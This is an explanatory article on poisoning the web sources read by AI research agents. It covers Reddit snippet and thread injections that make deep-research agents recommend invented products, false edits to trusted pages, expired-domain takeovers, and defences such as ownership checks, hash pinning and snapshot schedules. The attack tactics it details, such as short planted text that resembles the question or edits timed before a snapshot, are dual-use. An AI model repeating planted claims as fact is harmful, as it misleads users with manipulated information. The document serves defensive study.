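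So a false claim can succeed without Wikipedia when little else has been written about the subject. But a sensible trusted-domain list would include neither Germain's personal site nor 6nimmt.com, so the Wikipedia paragraph is the only part of either stunt that could have reached an agent confined to that list. Nobody tested that case. Measuring how much an edit to a trusted page improves a false claim's chances would take many invented claims, some on a new site and some on established pages, and planting them on the live pages would be vandalism.

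### Pages that many questions lead to

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, simulated the edits to avoid vandalism. Their study, first published in May, concerns deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. The attacker in their threat model can do what any member of the public can, such as post a comment on Reddit or edit a Wikipedia article. This is nearly the reverse of the model in Chen and colleagues' study, where the attacker could publish new pages but not edit Wikipedia.

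Such an attacker has to guess which page an agent will read without knowing how the user will phrase the question. Zhang and colleagues found that the phrasing often makes little difference, because the same few pages keep coming up. They measured this with a quantity they call recurrence. For a topic with n related questions q₁ to qₙ, the recurrence of a page u is

ρ(u) = (1/n) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(qᵢ)]

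where R(qᵢ) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question i. The bracketed term is 1 if the page is in that set and 0 if it is not, so ρ(u) is simply the share of the questions for which the agent retrieves the page. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, which gives that video a recurrence of 1. High recurrence only means that the page reaches the agent. The agent may still cut it for length or ignore it.

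The researchers used 176 questions in 11 topics, including how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract, where to have brunch in Detroit, which cryptocurrency to buy and which dating apps suit divorced men over 50. They drew the topics at random from a larger collection, but they had built that collection around subjects where forum advice is useful and someone could gain from manipulation, so the results do not represent web questions in general.

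They ran the questions through three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three searched Google through the same service and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, to write the reports. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs the systems retrieved led to user-generated pages. In every system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. Cancelling Xfinity had the most of these recurring pages, with 48 in STORM. Weight-loss supplements had at most one, perhaps because health authorities dominate those results.

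Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated addresses in each system. Wikipedia and four other platforms together supplied less than a tenth of them, or under 2% of everything retrieved. The study is therefore good evidence about discussion pages but much weaker evidence about encyclopedia articles, which people seldom need for questions such as where to have brunch.

For two commercial products, the researchers could see only which pages the final reports cited. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, including one video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited for 19 different questions. For OpenAI Deep Research, it was three of 748. An agent can read a page without citing it, so both products may have read more user-generated pages than these counts show.

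### Thirteen added words

To simulate an edit, the researchers placed their own software between the agent and the search service. For each system and topic, they chose the user-generated page that had come up most often. Whenever a search returned that page, the software added about 13 words to the end of its snippet to recommend something that does not exist. One addition, to the snippet of a Reddit thread, praised Sol Azteca, an imaginary Mexican restaurant near Austin. The resulting report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

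A typical snippet had about 25 words, so the addition lengthened it by half. These systems saw only the snippet of a Reddit thread, because Reddit blocks the simple requests they use to open pages.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered snippet | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
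| Report named it, counting only runs that returned the snippet | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The study's best-known figure, 38% to 51% in the last row of the table, is the share of reports that mention the invented product when the search engine has returned the altered snippet. The introduction defines it this way and the detailed results confirm it, but the abstract describes it as the share of generated reports that cite the planted text. Over all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product. For STORM, the search engine returned the snippet in 76.2% of runs, and the report named the product in 48.6% of those, which gives 37% overall. Triedman told Indicator, a publication on digital investigations, that the success rate was 20% to 40%, in line with the overall figures. He also said that a run costs an attacker about two cents, so trying out many questions beforehand would be cheap.

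These rates are far above the roughly 1% that Chen and colleagues found when they planted a recommendation only in a snippet. The main difference is probably that their agents also received a neutral page, while the agents here had only the snippet. Chen and colleagues also tested 13 models, some much newer than GPT-4o-mini, and used made-up pages instead of real Reddit threads. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

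Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rate to between 33% and 46%. Results also varied by subject. When Co-STORM received the altered snippet, it recommended the invented brunch restaurant in 89% of reports but the invented cryptocurrency in 30%, and STORM never recommended the cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency than of a made-up roadside assistance service, which blends into a discussion of alternatives to the motoring club AAA. In a separate test on the Xfinity questions, planting eight words got the product into 15% to 43% of the exposed reports, and Co-STORM and STORM reached their highest rates with about 20 words.

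In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman said that a short text is especially convincing to a model when it closely resembles the question. Zhang added that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. The experiment altered only user-generated pages, so it could not have tested Zhang's claim, and the tests by Song and by Schuster and their colleagues found that models clearly prefer some sources to others. A model may well prefer a government page and still repeat a Reddit comment when no government page recommends a restaurant.

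### When the agent reads the whole thread

A planted sentence that makes up a third of a snippet might have little effect in a long discussion. To test this, the researchers fetched full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, from an archive and added a passage of about 130 words to the end of each. They altered three pages per topic, and the planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved.

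The attack still worked. When an altered thread was retrieved, the report named the invented product in 52.5% of cases for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. Over all runs, the rates were 19%, 31% and 18%. The abstract describes the 30% to 53% range as citation rates from poisoning an entire subreddit, but in the results table these are rates of mention when an altered thread was retrieved, after three pages were altered. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from dilution small, but they compare these results with the snippet attack on a single page. Compared with the snippet attack on three pages, the rates fell by 9 to 12 percentage points, even though the planted passage was ten times as long. Long pages therefore seem to give a little protection.

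OmniThink was the most resistant in both tests. It splits pages into pieces and keeps only the three that best match each section of its report, and the planted piece was not always among them.

The simulation placed the attacker's text at the end of a thread, where it would be less effective than near the top, but in other ways it favored the attacker. The researchers chose their targets from the agents' own search records, whereas the attacker they describe can only query the search engine and hope to find the same pages. They also assumed that the search index already contained the new text, and they did not test how long a planted comment would survive Reddit's moderators. Survival times probably vary widely. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles on Russian history went undiscovered for more than a decade.

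### Supplements on Reddit

After an early version of the study appeared, moderators of Reddit groups about medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers this way. 404 Media describes a case on r/biohackers, which had banned discussion of peptides because of covert advertising. A user posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After the thread attracted comments, the user edited the post to add a link to the app, saying that people kept asking. The moderator, who believes the app's makers were behind the post, deleted the thread. Anyone who checked the thread before the edit would have seen no link. 404 Media does not report that any chatbot picked up the link.

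The Cornell team ran a second simulation with 460 questions adapted from real posts about supplements, most of them unapproved in the United States. They used only Co-STORM and only snippets. In the planted text, the writer claimed to have switched to another compound, which the researchers had made up. The search returned an altered snippet for 99 questions, and the reports for 46 questions (10% of the 460) mentioned the compound. The rate was lower than in the first simulation because the questions were more varied and fewer of them led to the same pages.

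Reddit told 404 Media that it has been detecting manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. This check may deter bots, but the app's makers could have posted by hand.

### Defences

The simplest defence is to stop the agent reading pages that the public can write on. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM by blocking eight platforms, including Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. This stops any attack through those sites. The agent did not run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so the average question drew on 10.2 web addresses instead of 12.5, and the reports were about 6% shorter.

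Blocking lowered the reports' measured quality only slightly, although the abstract states that it degrades them. The average score from an automated grader, which rated coverage, novelty, relevance and depth out of five, fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. The researchers argue that both measures are too blunt, since the score mostly reflects how well the model writes, and that readers lose first-hand experience that official pages lack. That loss is plausible for a question about brunch, but their data do not show it. On this evidence, a developer whose agent answers medical or legal questions gives up little by blocking such pages, as OpenAI's sample code for the semaglutide question does. The block would still miss public comments on sites outside the eight, and the researchers did not test it on STORM or OmniThink.

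Another option is to keep the pages and look for planted text in them. A common filter discards passages with unusually high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts their words poorly. It works against attacks that use strings of odd characters. But the planted recommendations had lower perplexity than genuine Reddit comments, so the filter would have discarded genuine comments and kept the planted ones. Three versions of the test that instead looked for unusually low perplexity scored only 0.62 to 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

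A language model could instead judge each passage. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls if the agent screened only user-generated pages, and 33% to 61% if it screened everything. They do not report how many planted passages such a judge would catch, so their tests do not fully support their claim that no defence stops the attack without harming the reports. Planted passages do look hard to identify, though. Zhang told 404 Media that real people recommend restaurants too, and that a moderator cannot forbid it.

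The researchers also checked whether manipulated reports look different from clean ones. A manipulated report and a clean report on the same question were more alike than two clean reports on the same topic usually are. But the two clean reports answered different questions, so one would expect them to differ more. Two clean reports on the same question would have made a fairer baseline. In any case, an operator who suspects an attack has no clean report to compare with.

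### Small changes to good documents

The edits about Stoner's tournament and the Cornell team's restaurants added text. An attacker can also change a name or number in an existing sentence, which leaves no promotional text to notice.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) made documents of this kind. They took pages that correctly answered 144 questions about fast-changing facts and had a model replace a name or value, along with anything else that had to change for consistency. For a question about who had the most Album of the Year wins, the altered page named someone else. A separate check confirmed that each altered passage supported the wrong answer and stayed close to the original in meaning.

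The researchers did not give a model an altered page on its own. They mixed up to five of them with up to five old pages carrying new dates, up to ten outdated or slightly off-topic pages, and the correct documents. The percentages are correct answers:

| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
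| With outdated and off-topic pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With false pages under suspicious addresses | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, with addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

With the false pages present, the models answered many fewer questions correctly, even though they always had the right documents too. The results do not separate the effect of the altered pages from that of the redated ones, and ten false pages for one question is a stronger attack than a single edit. But these models had conflicting sources to compare, while an agent that reads only an altered Wikipedia article may find no sign of a conflict.

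Hu and colleagues also ran a test that more closely resembles a false edit to a trusted site. In the fourth row, the false pages had addresses such as totally-real-news.info. When the researchers swapped the addresses of the false and correct documents and left the text unchanged, accuracy fell by another 23.6 percentage points. The models had apparently been rejecting many of the false pages because of their addresses. A false sentence added to Wikipedia would not give them that cue, because the page keeps Wikipedia's address.

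Asking a model to judge each document's relevance and reliability before answering helped somewhat. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 43.1% to 57.6% when it could see the suspicious addresses, but only from 34.0% to 43.1% when it could not, and Qwen3.8-27B showed a similar pattern. Some of the improvement therefore depended on a clue that an edit to a trusted page would not provide. Two people checked 30 of the questions and found that the right answer could still be identified in all of them despite the false pages, so the models had room to do better.

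### Why agents with the same list fail together

A developer can try to catch such errors by asking several agents and taking the majority answer, which works well if the agents make their mistakes independently.

Suppose five agents vote and each has a 0.02 probability of being misled. The majority is wrong if at least three of them are. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is

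10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.00008

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five agents are misled. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four agents out of five, respectively. The total is about 0.008%, or one vote in 13,000.

Now suppose that all five agents read the same page, that the page is false 2% of the time, and that every agent believes it. All five are wrong whenever the page is, so the majority is wrong 2% of the time, just as often as a single agent would be. Running the other four adds cost, and their agreement makes the answer look more reliable than it is.

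Real agents do not believe everything they read, but this improves a majority vote of five agents less than one might expect. If the page is false 4% of the time and each agent independently has a 50% chance of believing it when it is, a single agent is wrong 2% of the time. So is the majority, because at least three of the five believe a false page half the time. If the page is false 5.3% of the time and each agent has a 38% chance of believing it, about the rate for OmniThink in the snippet test, the majority would be wrong in about 1.5% of votes. Five copies of the same model would probably do worse, since they tend to react to a page in the same way.

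How often different agents read the same pages depends on their search tools. STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink all used the same search service, and many of the same user-generated pages kept recurring in them. Of the 54 that recurred in Co-STORM, 37 also recurred in STORM, as did 23 of the 40 that recurred in OmniThink. Products with different search services might share fewer pages, and Gemini's and OpenAI's research agents differed in how often they cited user-generated ones. Agents that share a trusted-domain list are more likely to read the same pages, because they have fewer to choose from. On an obscure subject, Wikipedia may be the only listed site with an answer.

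Sending the agents to different sites does not guarantee independent answers either. If four fan sites had copied the paragraph about the 6 Nimmt! championship, five agents could have read five separate domains and still all voted for Stoner. To avoid this, an operator would have to trace each answer to its original source and count the sources instead of the agents.

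## Checking whether a domain has changed hands

Registries publish some facts about most registrations, so outsiders can check condition (a), that the owner is still the one the reviewer assessed. To notice a new owner, a developer has to save those facts when adding a domain to a list and later compare them with the current ones.

### What to store

The most useful fact to save is the domain's creation date, which is when the current registration began. The developer should also save the registrar, the name servers (the machines that answer DNS lookups for the domain) and a history of the site's certificates. Software can look these up again before each read, or at fixed intervals, and suspend the entry if they suggest the domain has changed hands. A person then decides whether to approve the site again.

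In this invented example, a developer adds a small site about poisonous mushrooms to a list in March 2023 and first checks the site's record three years later.

| | Saved in March 2023 | Found in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creation date | 2 May 2009 | 11 February 2026 |
| Registrar | Company A | Company B |
| Name servers | A university's | A commercial host's |
| Registrant | Hidden | Hidden |
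| Certificates | Regular renewals | No new ones from May 2025 to February 2026 |

A creation date later than the developer's review is enough to suspend the entry. For example, a registration that began in 2026 cannot be the one the developer reviewed in 2023. The only saved record this test needs is the review date, so developers who noted when they added each domain could run it on their existing lists.

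The old registration probably ran out on its anniversary, 2 May 2025. If the grace period lasted 45 days, redemption 30 and pending delete five, the registry would have released the name around 21 July. Nobody owned it from then until February, so an agent's requests would have failed. Only answers that used the site from 11 February 2026 onwards need rechecking.

A monthly check would have found the domain in its redemption period by mid-July 2025, almost seven months before anyone else registered it.

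The record does not identify the person who registered the name in February. The new registrar and host suggest that a stranger registered it, but the old owner may have noticed the lapse late and bought the name back. The reviewer could ask the old owner, though not at an email address on the same domain, because a new owner would receive the message.

### What the records show and what they hide

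In January 2025 ICANN replaced WHOIS with the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) as the definitive source for generic domains. RDAP returns records that software can easily read. IETF's *RDAP JSON Responses* (2021), the standard that defines these records, gives each event in a domain's history a type, such as "registration" or "last changed", and a date. The record may omit who made the change.

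The availability of registration data varies outside generic endings such as .com. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that Germany's .de returns no registration dates and Estonia's .ee has no RDAP service. Some servers also refused queries that came too quickly. A check therefore has to distinguish missing data from changed data, or it will suspend good sites whenever a server is busy.

An expired domain can also compromise the lookup service. The operator of .mobi moved its WHOIS server to a new domain and let the old one lapse. According to SC Media's *Old WHOIS domain could have issued countless fraudulent TLS/SSL certificates*, researchers at the security company watchTowr Labs bought the old domain for $20. Within days they received about 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems that still used it. An attacker in their place could have sent those systems false ownership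 records. RDAP has a standard way of finding the right server, which should make systems less likely to query an outdated one.

To comply with privacy rules, registrars commonly remove the registrant's name and contact details from a domain's record, and many owners use a privacy service that substitutes its own details. ICANN's current policy, which was written to comply with data protection laws and took effect in August 2025, may make company owners easier to identify. In its *ICANN Registration Data Policy Update*, the corporate registrar CSC told clients that it would publish their organisation's name unless they objected.

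The same policy will cause false alarms for anyone who compares whole records. Beckman (2025), in *GoDaddy deleting most ancillary registration contact information*, reproduces GoDaddy's notice that it would stop displaying technical, administrative and billing contacts for most domains and delete the extra data. A record saved in 2023 would differ from today's even if the owner had done nothing.

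DNS history can reveal a lapse that the registration record does not show. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues combined daily lists of active domains with their own DNS scans and looked for gaps. They treated a gap of 80 days or more as strong evidence that a registration had ended. Shorter gaps might be outages, so the researchers ignored them unless RDAP showed a new creation date. This rule misses a domain that a dropcatcher registers as soon as it becomes free if RDAP has no creation date for it.

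Certificate logs, which are public records of newly issued certificates, are weaker evidence. Many certificates last 90 days or less, so a new one usually means only a routine renewal. A long gap between certificates is more informative. An old certificate doesn't prove that the owner is the same, because certificates can outlast a registration. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma et al., 2023) examines this problem. According to a summary published by the Internet Society, changes of owner caused it for about 1,200 domains a day between 2013 and 2021.

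### Sales, lapses and mergers

The creation-date test misses domains sold before deletion, because they keep their original date. Dynadot's *If I win a domain in the Expired Auction* confirms this for expired auctions, and it is also true of private sales. A buyer who wants to inherit a domain's trust undetected therefore has a reason to buy it before deletion.

The developer then has to rely on indirect signs. *BygoneSSL CAB*, a set of slides presented to the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets standards for certificates, gives rules for weighing them. Under its rules, a change looks like a renewal if the expiry date moves forward by a whole number of years, give or take a day. A new date unrelated to the old one suggests a transfer, as does a change in both the contact emails and the registrar when the privacy setting stays the same.

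The last rule is weaker now that contact emails are often hidden. A domain bought at an expired-domain auction would presumably also keep its usual anniversary, so the purchase would look like a renewal. Infoblox points out that owners of large portfolios also move domains between registrars, so a change of registrar alone is weak evidence of a new owner.

False alarms also arise when an owner lets a domain lapse and then recovers it. Carlini and colleagues ran into this when they used purchase dates to search for past attacks on an image dataset. An exact comparison of the images flagged three domains. One belonged to the speculator described earlier. The other two had lapsed but never changed owner, and their owners had re-encoded the images. Three cases are too few to give a false-alarm rate, but they show why a person should look at a suspended entry before deleting it.

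A merger changes a site's owner but may not change what the site publishes. Danny Sullivan, then Google's search liaison, made this point about TechCrunch in an article that BusinessGhana reposted. The technology news site had passed from AOL to Oath, Verizon Media and Yahoo, which the investment firm Apollo later bought. Strictly, each sale broke condition (a), yet few reviewers would have dropped the site. A reviewer has to judge whether the same editors are still in charge, which registration records don't show.

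An ownership check also misses captured subdomains. Checking the subdomain's DNS record for changes would not help either, because the attacker leaves it unchanged. An unexpected certificate for a long-unused subdomain might reveal the takeover. A simpler precaution is to list the exact hosts the agent needs instead of the whole domain.

### Asking a model who owns a domain

A developer might use a language model with access to registration data to make these judgements. Mashood and Nabeel (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, tested four models on the related task of deciding whether a domain belonged to a given brand. For each of 36 brands that phishers often imitate, they collected up to 50 domains the brand owned and 50 that it did not.

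Without tools, the models nearly always answered no and rejected 74% to 92% of the brands' real domains. With live WHOIS lookups, they rejected 20% to 33%. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, which combines how many real domains a model finds with how often its "yes" answers are right, averaged over the brands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, from 0.22 to 0.87 with WHOIS and web search together. Almost all of that gain came from WHOIS, and the model did worse with search alone than with no tools.

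In the best setting, the model accepted only one of 1,795 domains that did not belong to the brand, but rejected 295 of 1,498 that did. Used to check a trusted-domain list, it would miss very few impostor domains but wrongly flag many legitimate ones.

The scores probably overstate how well the method works. Mashood and Nabeel relied partly on WHOIS records to decide the right answers, so the lookup gave the models some of the same evidence. Also, most of the wrong domains were machine-generated misspellings and variations of brand names, which are quite unlike a charity's former domain.

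The task also differs from detecting a change of owner. The models had to match a domain to a famous company at one point in time, often with the company's name in the record. Detecting a change of owner requires comparing two points in time, and the owner of a small specialist site may never have been named in the record. A few lines of code can detect a changed creation date without a model. A model might be more useful in other cases, such as working out from news reports whether two companies have merged, but this study did not test that.

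### What package indexes have done

The clearest working precedent comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of Python software whose users prove who they are by email. If a user's email domain expires, a stranger can register it, request a password reset and perhaps take over the user's packages. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) records at least one such attack, in 2022.

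PyPI now checks the status of its users' email domains through a commercial service. When a domain enters its redemption period, PyPI marks the addresses on it as unverified and stops sending password resets to them. By August 2025 it had marked more than 1,800 addresses as unverified, about 1,500 of them in the first batch. PyPI does not report how many of those domains were later registered by someone else, so the count doesn't show how many attacks the checks prevented.

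The timing is well chosen. PyPI describes a daily process but an interval of 30 days, so it presumably checks each domain about once a month. Redemption and pending delete together last 35 days, so PyPI should check a domain that goes through both at least once before its release. By acting then, PyPI avoids waiting for a new creation date, which appears only after someone else has registered the name.

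PyPI acknowledges that its check will not detect a domain transferred without expiring, and it assumes that both parties to such a transfer are acting legitimately. That assumption is harder to defend for a trusted-domain list, because a legitimate buyer may still publish worse information than the previous owner. PyPI's check would probably also miss a domain auctioned after it expires but before it enters the redemption period.

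Maven Central, the Java store discussed earlier, shows the risk of a partial clean-up. Sonatype, which runs the store, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts linked to expired domains. But Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 214 sections of the store where new software was published after the section's domain had lapsed and been registered again, in some cases as recently as 2026. They did not establish who published the software, and some of the publishers may be the original owners, who had recovered their domains.

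The same researchers compared two ways of linking domains to cryptocurrency wallets in the Ethereum Name Service. The first checks ownership only once, and nearly a quarter of its links remained after the domain's registration had ended. The second checks a signed DNS record every time a link is used, which prevents this problem. More than 10,000 of its links stopped working automatically after their DNS records disappeared.

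A trusted-domain list could not use the second method unchanged. If the old owner proved control with a public DNS record, a buyer could find the record in a DNS archive and publish it again. The owner would instead need to sign something with a secret key that does not pass to the buyer, and few publishers would do that for every developer who lists their domain.

### Google's policy on expired domains

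Google acts against a domain because of what its new owner publishes, not because it changed hands. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) bans buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little value, such as turning a former medical site into a poor-quality casino site. Google may rank such a site lower or remove it, and owners can appeal against a manual penalty. Google allows owners to use an old domain for a new, original site made for people.

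*The Hairpin*, a website run by women, stopped publishing in 2018, and its domain expired in 2023. The buyer filled the site with AI-generated articles and kept some of the old ones, but replaced their authors' names with those of men who had no online presence. In March 2024, Search Engine Journal found that Google had removed the site from its index. The removal came around the time of the new policy, but the report included no explanation from Google. By then, the site had had a new owner for months.

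The policy covers only content of little value, so it gives little protection against a buyer who restores a respected reference site and alters a few facts. Sullivan said Google can recognise when a domain changes ownership, but did not explain how or what happens as a result.

### Five hundred domains or the whole web

Checking each domain on a list of 500 once a day requires only about one lookup every three minutes, and would reveal a new creation date within a day. Checking a domain before each use would shorten the delay further but add a request each time. A developer who can make fewer lookups could concentrate them in the weeks after each domain's renewal date, when most lapses occur.

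The larger demand is on people's time. If 15% of the entries had lapsed, as in Maven Central, the first check would suspend about 75 sites. A reviewer could work through those in a few days and replace any permanently closed site with a fixed copy of its old pages. Later checks would raise fewer alarms, though sites that changed hosts or registrars would still trigger some.

Checking domains across the open web is much harder. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues made 149 million successful RDAP queries, covering 113 million domains, over more than two years. Checking those domains daily would take that many queries in less than a day and a half. Bulk data are also slow and incomplete. According to *DarkDNS* (2024), Verisign once sold a rapid feed of changes to .com but ended it because it could be abused. Even with the best public data, the study detected only a third of the very short-lived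 domains known to one European registry.

An agent on the open web could look up each domain's registration date as it reads, but it has no review date to compare it with. It would need other evidence that the domain had been registered before, such as an archived page older than the current registration. That test would flag tens of thousands of newly re-registered names a day, too many for anyone to review, and most of them would probably be harmless. Search companies are better placed to run the test because they already hold dated copies of pages, and they could lower a site's inherited rank without deciding whether its new owner is honest.

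## Pinning sources to a fixed copy

If an agent reads a page exactly as a reviewer approved it, later changes to the domain's owner or the page's text cannot affect the answer. Developers can arrange this through snapshot pinning, which makes an agent read one fixed, identified copy of a source instead of whatever the live address returns. They can do it in several ways:

- The developer saves a copy, and the agent reads that without contacting the site.
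- The agent fetches the live page, but its software accepts the page only if its content hash matches the one recorded at the review.
- For Wikipedia, the developer lists the permanent link to one revision of an article instead of the article's ordinary address.

A saved copy remains available if the site disappears, but copyright may limit what a developer can store. A hash avoids the copyright problem because it is only a short string, but the agent can't recover the original text from it if the page changes. A Wikipedia permanent link relies on Wikipedia for storage and fixes only the article's main text. Images and templates (blocks of content shared between articles) appear in their current versions, so someone who edits a template can change what a pinned article displays.

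### The hash check

Suppose a developer approves a PDF of drug doses on a hospital's website. The check then works as follows:

1. At the review, the software downloads the file x and computes h = H(x). H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
2. The developer saves h, the address and the date in a place that the hospital's site cannot alter.
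3. When the agent later requests the address, the software computes H(x′) for the file x′ that arrives.
4. If H(x′) = h, the software gives the file to the model. Otherwise it discards the file.

Changing one digit in the PDF changes its SHA-256 hash, and cryptographers consider it infeasible to find a second file with the same hash. A matching hash therefore shows that the file has not changed since the review. This check stops split-view poisoning, provided the software hashes the same download that it gives the model. If the software downloaded the file once to check it and again for the model to read, a server could send the approved version the first time and a different one the second.

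A match does not show that the doses are correct. If the hospital printed a wrong dose before the review and the reviewer missed it, the file would pass every later check.

### How often harmless changes fail

Carlini and colleagues measured how many good files a strict hash check would reject. They had downloaded a dataset of 3.3 million images in 2018, and in 2023 they downloaded it again from the same addresses. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available.

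Almost all of those changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images. The search for past attacks described earlier covered the same dataset and found only the speculator's advertisements.

Whole web pages can be even less stable than images. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023) tested archived pages, which should never change. They downloaded 16,627 pages from 17 archives 39 times each over 442 days. About 88% of the pages produced more than one hash, and roughly one in six of those produced a different hash every time.

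The researchers hashed everything on the page, including images, style sheets and scripts. Archives add banners with current information and sometimes substitute a copy of an image made at a different time. An agent usually needs only the words, so hashing the extracted text should cause fewer false alarms, though the study did not measure how many fewer. The developer would have to extract the text the same way each time, because an update to the extraction software could change the hash of every page on the list.

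### Fingerprints that tolerate small changes

A perceptual hash is a looser fingerprint, based on an image's general appearance, so a resized photograph gets the same or nearly the same fingerprint as the original. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, and checking images against them would accept many that a strict check rejects.

Carlini and colleagues argue that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent poisoning, because an attacker can adjust a harmful image until its hash matches that of the approved one. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes a similar weakness in C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to media files. An attacker can craft a file that matches the loose fingerprint of a genuine file and so acquires that file's record of origin.

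With text, the attacker may not need a technical trick, because software that accepted any page at least 99% identical to the approved version would accept a long page on drug doses with one digit changed. It would be safer to keep using the approved copy while a reviewer looks at the exact differences.

### Which datasets adopted hashes

Of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues first studied, only PubFig and FaceScrub already came with cryptographic hashes. Neither had an official download program. For each dataset, the researchers found that only one of the six most popular unofficial programs could check the hashes, and the one for PubFig required the user to run a separate script.

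After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six more datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. LAION-5B's earlier hashes covered only each image's address and caption, which stay the same when someone replaces the image. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is optional, so it protects only people who turn it on.

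Adoption did not become routine. The three newer datasets that still lacked hashes were MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, all from 2023.

### When the pinned copy is wrong

A pin taken during an attack preserves the false text even after an editor corrects the live page. If a hash was recorded at that moment, the software would reject the corrected text, because the hash matches only the false version.

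A pinned copy can become outdated even if it was accurate when saved. If a health agency withdraws a dosing recommendation the day after a developer saves the page, the agent will keep giving the old advice. Because the agent also cites a respected source, the user has little reason to doubt the advice unless the answer includes the date the copy was saved.

When agents share a pinned copy of a source, any error in it reaches all of them. If a live page is briefly vandalized, agents that read it at different hours might disagree, and the disagreement could alert someone. Agents that share a copy with the error all give the same wrong answer. But a shared copy is easier to repair, because the operator can replace one file for all the agents and, if the logs record which copy each answer used, find the answers that need correcting.

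### Daily, monthly and yearly copies

Replacing the pinned copy more often keeps it more current but gives an attacker more chances to get false text into it. In an invented example, a vandal changes a Wikipedia article once a year and the false text lasts six hours. The developer could save a new copy every day, every 30 days or every year.

If the vandal doesn't know when the developer makes copies, a daily copy has a 25% chance (6/24) of falling within those six hours, and a copy made every 30 days has a 0.8% chance (6/720). Multiplying the chance by the number of days the copy stays in use gives the expected number of days the agent reads false text.

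The table also includes a vandal who knows the schedule and makes one edit an hour before a copy. This case is based on Carlini and colleagues' finding that about 32% of reversions on English Wikipedia took longer than an hour.

| | Daily | Every 30 days | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an untimed edit enters a copy | 25% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Time the false copy stays in use | 1 day | 30 days | 1 year |
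| Expected days of false text, untimed edit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected days of false text, timed edit | 0.3 | 10 | 117 |
| Average age of the copy | 12 hours | 15 days | 6 months |

The untimed edit causes an average of six hours of false text under every schedule, the same as if the agent read the live page. Pinning without review therefore makes errors from brief, random vandalism rarer but longer, without reducing the average exposure.

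An edit timed to land just before a page is copied does far more damage when copies are infrequent. To keep false text in front of the agent for a year, a vandal would have to get it copied before editors removed it every day if copies were made daily, but only once if they were made yearly. A developer can remove most of the advantage of timing an edit by making copies at random times and keeping those times private.

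But if false text stays up indefinitely, as it might on a captured domain, every schedule eventually picks it up, after an average of 12 hours, 15 days or six months. Longer intervals give people more time to discover the problem, but they delay honest corrections by just as much.

A developer can separate good changes from bad only by reviewing each new copy. For a list of 500 pages, that would take 182,500 reviews a year with daily copies, 6,000 with monthly copies and 500 with yearly copies. Skipping pages whose text has not changed could reduce the work.

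### Copies kept by search companies

Some agents already read stored pages by default. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (2026), OpenAI's Codex searches a cached index in its standard restricted modes. This reduces its exposure to instructions planted on live pages, but the results may be out of date. In June 2026 OpenAI added an "indexed" mode. It allows live searches but limits direct page access to addresses that OpenAI's server has approved, according to Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search* (2026). If that approval covers only the address, the page itself could still have changed.

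ChatGPT has a similar setting for workplaces that limits web search to indexed and cached pages, as described in OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. In another version of the guide, OpenAI warns that these pages may be missing, incomplete or older than the live ones.

These services give many agents a shared stored copy, but the copy is not strictly pinned. OpenAI decides when to refresh it, so next month an agent could read different text that the developer never approved. A developer who wants a fixed version has to save it or find someone else to keep it.

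### Whether web archives keep pages unchanged

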